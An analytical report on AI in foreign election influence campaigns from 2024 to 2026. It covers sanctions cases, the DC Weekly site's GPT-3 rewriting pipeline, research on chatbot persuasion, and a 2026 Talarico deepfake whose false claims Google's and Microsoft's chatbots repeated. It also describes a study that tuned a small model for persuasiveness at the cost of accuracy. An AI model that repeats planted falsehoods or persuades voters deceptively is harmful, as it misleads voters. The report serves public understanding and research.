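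On 18 October the FBI said that what Wray had chiefly warned about had now happened. *Just So You Know* (2024), a public notice from the FBI and CISA, states that generative AI tools "have lowered the barrier" for foreign actors to run more sophisticated campaigns. The agencies said they were seeing foreign actors make and distribute more compelling articles, pictures and deepfakes "at greater speed and scale".

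The notice gives few examples of this, and the July bot farm is the only Russian operation it explicitly connects with AI. It also describes the seizure of more than 32 domains, some of which imitated the Washington Post and Fox News, and charges against employees of a Russian state media outlet who had secretly funded an American company. The company spent nearly $10 million spreading pro-Russian messages. The FBI and CISA did not say that either case involved AI. They were more tentative about Iran than ODNI had been a month earlier, writing that it was "probably" using generative AI.

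The clearest case of a foreign government using AI against the election became public only after the vote. On 31 December the United States imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that works directly with a GRU unit. According to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the centre's staff used generative AI to write false stories quickly, then placed them on a network of at least 100 websites that imitated real news outlets. Because several sites carried the same story, they seemed to confirm one another.

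The centre also built its own server to run the AI tools, to avoid foreign web-hosting companies that would have blocked it. The GRU helped pay for the server, the websites and the rent on the apartment where the server was kept. The centre partly met ODNI's conditions because it had its own place to run AI tools and its own outlets for what they produced, though the fact that it owned 100 websites doesn't show whether anyone read them.

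The Treasury also said that the centre had manipulated a video to make baseless accusations against a vice-presidential candidate. This is probably the Walz material. Officials listed it separately from the centre's use of generative AI, which suggests that the forgers may have used another method.

The server in the apartment is good evidence for Wray's point that AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce, but weaker evidence for his point about new and less skilled adversaries, since the GRU had years of experience. The same round of sanctions covered an organisation within Iran's Revolutionary Guard that had planned influence operations since at least 2023. The Treasury Department did not describe that group using AI.

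Russia, Iran and China have long denied meddling in American elections. Russia's embassy in Washington and Iran's mission to the United Nations did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the sanctions, according to Reuters' *US sanctions Iran, Russia over alleged 2024 election interference* (2024). The weight a denial deserves depends partly on what the accuser has published. Outsiders can read affidavits about the bot farm and examine pieces of its code. For the autumn videos, the agencies offered only their judgment, based on intelligence that remains secret and on the videos' similarity to earlier Russian work. The sanctions announcement gave plenty of detail but no supporting documents.

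### The assessment that stayed secret

The intelligence agencies completed a fuller assessment, called "Foreign Threats to the 2024 US Election", on 21 January 2025. The law requires ODNI to publish such assessments within 60 days of the end of an election cycle, but Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee complained that it had still not released this one as of July 2026.

In *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*, Matishak (2026) reports some of the assessment's findings from anonymous sources. According to these sources, the agencies found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the presidential election. They judged Russia's influence campaign the most significant and found that China had targeted specific races. The sources expected a public version soon. Matishak reports nothing from the assessment about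 AI, so the September 2024 update remains the best official comparison of how the three countries used AI.

Matishak also reported on briefings to Congress before the 2026 midterms. Officials said that a wider range of actors was now running influence campaigns because AI tools had spread, and they mentioned Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese militia, and other groups with fewer resources. Wray had predicted much the same for 2024.

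## How much difference did AI make?

Arguments about AI in the 2024 election often mix three questions: how much AI-made material circulated, whether AI made foreign operations cheaper or better (the core of Wray's warning), and whether any of it changed what voters believed or how they voted. Platforms, fact-checkers and researchers have counted AI content, which helps answer the first question. The best evidence on the second comes from a Russian-linked website that accidentally published some of its AI instructions. Large experiments address the third, but they tested paid volunteers and did not measure how a foreign government's operations affected American votes.

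### Counting AI content

The most quoted number comes from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, reported in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during the year's major elections, including those in the United States, India, Britain and the European Union.

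The figure's denominator is misinformation that fact-checkers had rated on Meta's own apps. That leaves out posts they never reviewed, and everything on other platforms and on the fake news sites that Russian operatives ran. The gap matters for the American election in particular because Clegg wrote that the false election videos linked to Russia were posted on X and Telegram instead of Meta's apps. Fact-checkers also judge whether a claim is false, and they may not be able to tell whether a chatbot wrote it. As Clegg worded it, the figure compares political AI content with misinformation of every kind, so AI's share of political misinformation alone could be higher.

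Other counts are also low. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, two researchers who think people have overestimated AI's effect on elections, collected several in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). The News Literacy Project found AI in about 6% of the false election claims it documented in the United States. Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation, found it in 1.35% of 1,695 fact-checks. In India, researchers found AI content in fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages. The percentages aren't comparable with one another, since each group chose what to check in its own way.

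In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every entry in WIRED's database of known uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate in California who had laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters.

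Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated what it would have cost to make a similar fake without AI in each of the 39 deceptive cases, by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor. The estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. They concluded that AI had not fundamentally changed political misinformation, because fakes were already cheap and the hard part was getting people to see and believe them.

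This is a good argument about single fakes, but it is weaker for the operations Wray had in mind because it is based on the cost of one item. A government that wants one video of a candidate can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but that cost adds up quickly for a network of 100 websites that needs new articles every day.

Many of the known cases were also domestic. The most famous AI fake of the campaign, the New Hampshire robocall in Joe Biden's voice, came from an American political consultant. It told people not to vote in the January 2024 primary and reached up to 20,000 voters, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. The Federal Communications Commission imposed a $6 million fine. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a voice impersonator could have recorded the same message, and that it could only work on people who believed the president was phoning them personally.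 The robocall does suggest that someone without a government's resources could make a convincing fake, which fits Wray's point about a lower barrier to entry, but it doesn't show whether more foreign adversaries took part.

### What the counts miss

Some researchers think the data are too limited to support either the alarm or the dismissal. In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brookings Institution, 2025), Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta agree that the worst predictions did not come true, but they think it rash to declare that AI didn't matter. They object, for example, to Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that political misinformation is not an AI problem.

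Their reason is practical. They spent months trying to build a full archive of AI in American political communication and found 71 examples. They worked with the trade association for political consultants, but very few consultants submitted any. So research assistants looked through the political ads in Meta's and Google's public archives by hand for a small grey "digitally created" label, which nobody could search for because the companies had left it out of the data researchers can download. Three other trackers also had fewer than 100 examples each. A Purdue University team that searched more broadly had just under 500, going back to 2017.

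Brennen and colleagues mostly looked for material from American campaigns, so their archive would have revealed little about Russia or Iran even if it had been complete. But the problem they describe is worse for foreign operations, because the people running them try to hide.

These counts include only cases that somebody caught. A clumsy deepfake of a famous politician ends up in a database, but a fluent comment from a fake voter in Ohio probably doesn't. This selection problem is especially important here because Wray had predicted that AI would make foreign influence harder to detect. The counts would be low if he was right, but they would also be low if there was very little AI content to find, so a low count neither refutes nor supports him. Anyone who thinks there was a lot of hidden AI content needs other evidence.

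*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) provides a little evidence from interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around those countries' 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, journalists, officials and political consultants. Interviewees had expected deceptive deepfakes but saw relatively few. They found AI was useful in less visible ways, such as working across languages and rewording one message many times so that the copies seem to come from different people. A count of deepfakes would not include these uses. Taiwan and India differ from the United States, but both face heavy online propaganda, and Russia and Iran could use the same methods on American voters.

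Clegg, however, wrote that AI had not stopped Meta from breaking up covert networks, because its investigators look at how accounts behave rather than what they post. The FBI traced the RT bot farm through email addresses, which also suggests that investigators can find networks that use AI without relying on their content. Clegg's evidence is limited because Meta can only report on the networks it found.

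Simon and Altay accept that much better data are needed, but argue that a large effect would have shown up anyway, for instance as an unusual gap between the polls and the results. They think the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones. That seems about right, since polls are often off by a few points and so wouldn't help detect a small shift in a close state.

### Did AI make propaganda cheaper or better?

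Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), researchers at Clemson University and the University of Zurich, avoided part of the selection problem by studying one operation before and after it adopted AI. In *Generative propaganda*, they examined DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. They collected its articles before the BBC, working with Clemson, exposed the site in December 2023.

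Until September 2023, DC Weekly copied articles almost word for word, mostly from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and replaced their names with its own. Around 20 September, it began feeding articles from Fox News and Russian state media into OpenAI's GPT-3, which rewrote them with the slant the operators wanted. The researchers know this because the site sometimes accidentally published the software's notes with the articles. According to one note, the article favoured Republicans and Trump and showed Democrats and Biden in a negative light. Other leaked notes included importance scores for source articles, so the operators were probably using AI to pick stories as well.

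Wack and colleagues compared the site's output before and after the switch, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. The site had published less in the two months before the switch, so they used its busier earlier period as a conservative baseline. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times as high, and the articles covered a wider range of topics.

The team then showed articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period, to a sample of 880 American adults. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier experiment, *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?*, likewise found that GPT-3 could match real foreign propaganda when a person edited its instructions or chose its best output.

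This is the strongest public evidence that AI helped a foreign operation aimed at Americans, though it covers one site in the year before the election. The researchers can't rule out other changes at DC Weekly at the same time, such as new staff or more money. Copying other people's articles was already very cheap, but AI let the site take a story from almost any outlet, including a mainstream one, and reword it with the political slant it wanted without making it less convincing.

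Most of this material was background that made the site look like a real newspaper, so that its operators could slip in more than a dozen invented stories. One claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. The study does not say that AI wrote that story, so people may have written the invented stories themselves and used AI for the routine background material.

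Russia's Internet Research Agency had about 400 people in 2016 and published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. By comparison, DC Weekly averaged around 650 articles a week over the eight months of the study. The comparison is rough because the agency's staff invented people and arguments while DC Weekly recycled news, and nobody outside the site knows how many people worked on it.

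Meta saw smaller benefits across the covert networks it took down, where Clegg said AI had brought "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains". ODNI made a similar judgment in September 2024, that AI was speeding up foreign influence operations but not revolutionizing them. DC Weekly's results are compatible with this, since publishing more than twice as many articles doesn't necessarily bring in twice as many readers.

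### Did it change beliefs or votes?

Simon and Altay's main argument is that AI content could do little to change votes, because voters already have party loyalties and other long-standing views. Campaigns struggle to shift these even with enormous budgets, and more than $15 billion went into the 2024 US election cycle. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate in general elections. They found the same in nine new experiments of their own. In another study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters were shown an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and the effects were minimal.

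Simon and Altay see further obstacles for AI-made falsehoods. These have to reach voters, whose attention is already taken up. The people who consume the most misinformation tend to seek it out and to agree with it already. Trust in the source also matters more than how polished a fake is. They think politicians' willingness to lie and break norms did far more damage in 2024 than AI.

Much of this holds up well, but one step is now dated. Simon and Altay wrote that chatbots were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages, and cited experiments with older models. Kalla himself has since helped produce different results. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report two experiments they ran in 2025 with 19,145 people and seven newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

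In the first experiment, some participants discussed in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants with a chatbot that argued in favour, while others watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person making the case. The video raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by about 20. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved about 14% of people, compared with an estimated 6% for a campaign ad that Chen and colleagues had tested in an earlier study. In that study, which used an older model, they had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

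These effects are large, but they should be interpreted with some caution. The researchers asked people for their opinions on policies, rather than candidates, immediately after the conversation. The typical chatbot also wrote more than 600 words, which take longer to read than a short video takes to watch, so some of its advantage may come from the extra time people spent with it.

Effects on the choice of president were smaller. Before the 2024 election, David Rand and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Trump or Harris. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) reports that the conversations slightly strengthened support among people who already preferred the chatbot's candidate and had a stronger effect on those who initially opposed that candidate. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade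 voters*, put the shifts at about two or three points on a 100-point scale. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how well the results apply to real campaigns. Rand told Scientific American that the findings challenge the usual view that changing people's minds about politics is exceedingly difficult.

The largest study helps explain why 2024 is a poor guide to what AI can do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. A conversation with a chatbot was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. In one experiment, more than a third of the effect remained a month later. Nearly all the foreign AI material that officials described in 2024 was of the weaker kind, such as posts, articles, pictures and videos. The RT bot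 farm's personas even tended to avoid answering private messages.

Hackenburg and colleagues also took a small, freely available model and trained a second model to pick whichever of the first one's draft replies was most likely to change someone's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model. The result supports Wray's view that AI helps weaker adversaries, because a small model can run on a laptop, where no AI company can monitor it. But the training used more than 56,000 conversations with people whose opinions the researchers had measured. Methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, though inaccuracy would matter less to a propagandist than to most people.

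Researchers pay people to argue with a chatbot, but a foreign government can't easily do that with American voters, so reaching them is still an unsolved problem. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, once the cost of reaching people is included. But it also finds that traditional methods are much easier to scale up, so chatbots were probably not yet a substantial threat. It expects the risk to grow as more people use chatbots.

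Labeling AI content may also do less than people hope. Technology companies promised in their 2024 accord to try to label deepfakes. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that AI-written arguments about policy shifted opinions by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, and that telling readers AI was the author made no significant difference. Labels might work better on fake videos, because viewers would learn that the event never happened, while readers of a labeled argument learn only who wrote it.

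### The 2026 midterms

In *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) warned that the relative calm of 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability". Fakes have since become harder to spot. The American Prospect noted in 2026 that people in 2024 could often recognise AI pictures by extra fingers and other obvious mistakes, and that campaign staff had worried about a public backlash if they used AI. By 2026 that worry had faded. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reading out his own old social media posts, with a tiny "AI Generated" label in the corner.

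Foreign governments were active as well. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026) relayed a New York Times report from September that Russia had launched new online operations, some using AI-generated disinformation. In October, Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) described fake videos of celebrities urging Americans not to vote for Democrats. US intelligence attributed the videos to Russia. They are a clearer case of foreign deepfakes aimed at American voters than most of what officials described in 2024, when they often did not make clear whether a Russian video used AI.

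Operatives may be using AI for more than making content. Drozdiak (2026) reported in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that foreign actors had used ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns abroad, though it wasn't clear whether they were doing so against the midterms. Senator Mark Warner told her that the tools could help foreign actors choose audiences and work out how to be more effective. Officials said in 2024 that targeting was one of the areas in which foreign actors were behind.

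The difference between the number of known cases in 2024 and 2026 should not be read as a trend, because both the technology and the effort to find cases changed. The effort changed because the federal government had scaled back its work against foreign disinformation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* Much of the public evidence now comes from technology companies and independent monitors, whose reports offer only a glimpse of what foreign operatives are doing, according to Tisler's *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (2026).

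A second fake video of Talarico appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, and falsely accused him of misconduct. The video was linked to Russia and probably AI-generated, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims to users. Jessica Brandt, who used to run ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center, wrote about it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

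Lee Foster had objected in 2024 that AI did nothing to help propagandists reach people. A chatbot that repeats a false story to anyone who asks about a candidate would start to change that, and the story would have the credibility of a Google or Microsoft product. The effect would depend on how many voters get their news from chatbots. In the international surveys that Simon and Altay cite, the share was still small but had risen from 5% in 2024 to 7% in 2025.
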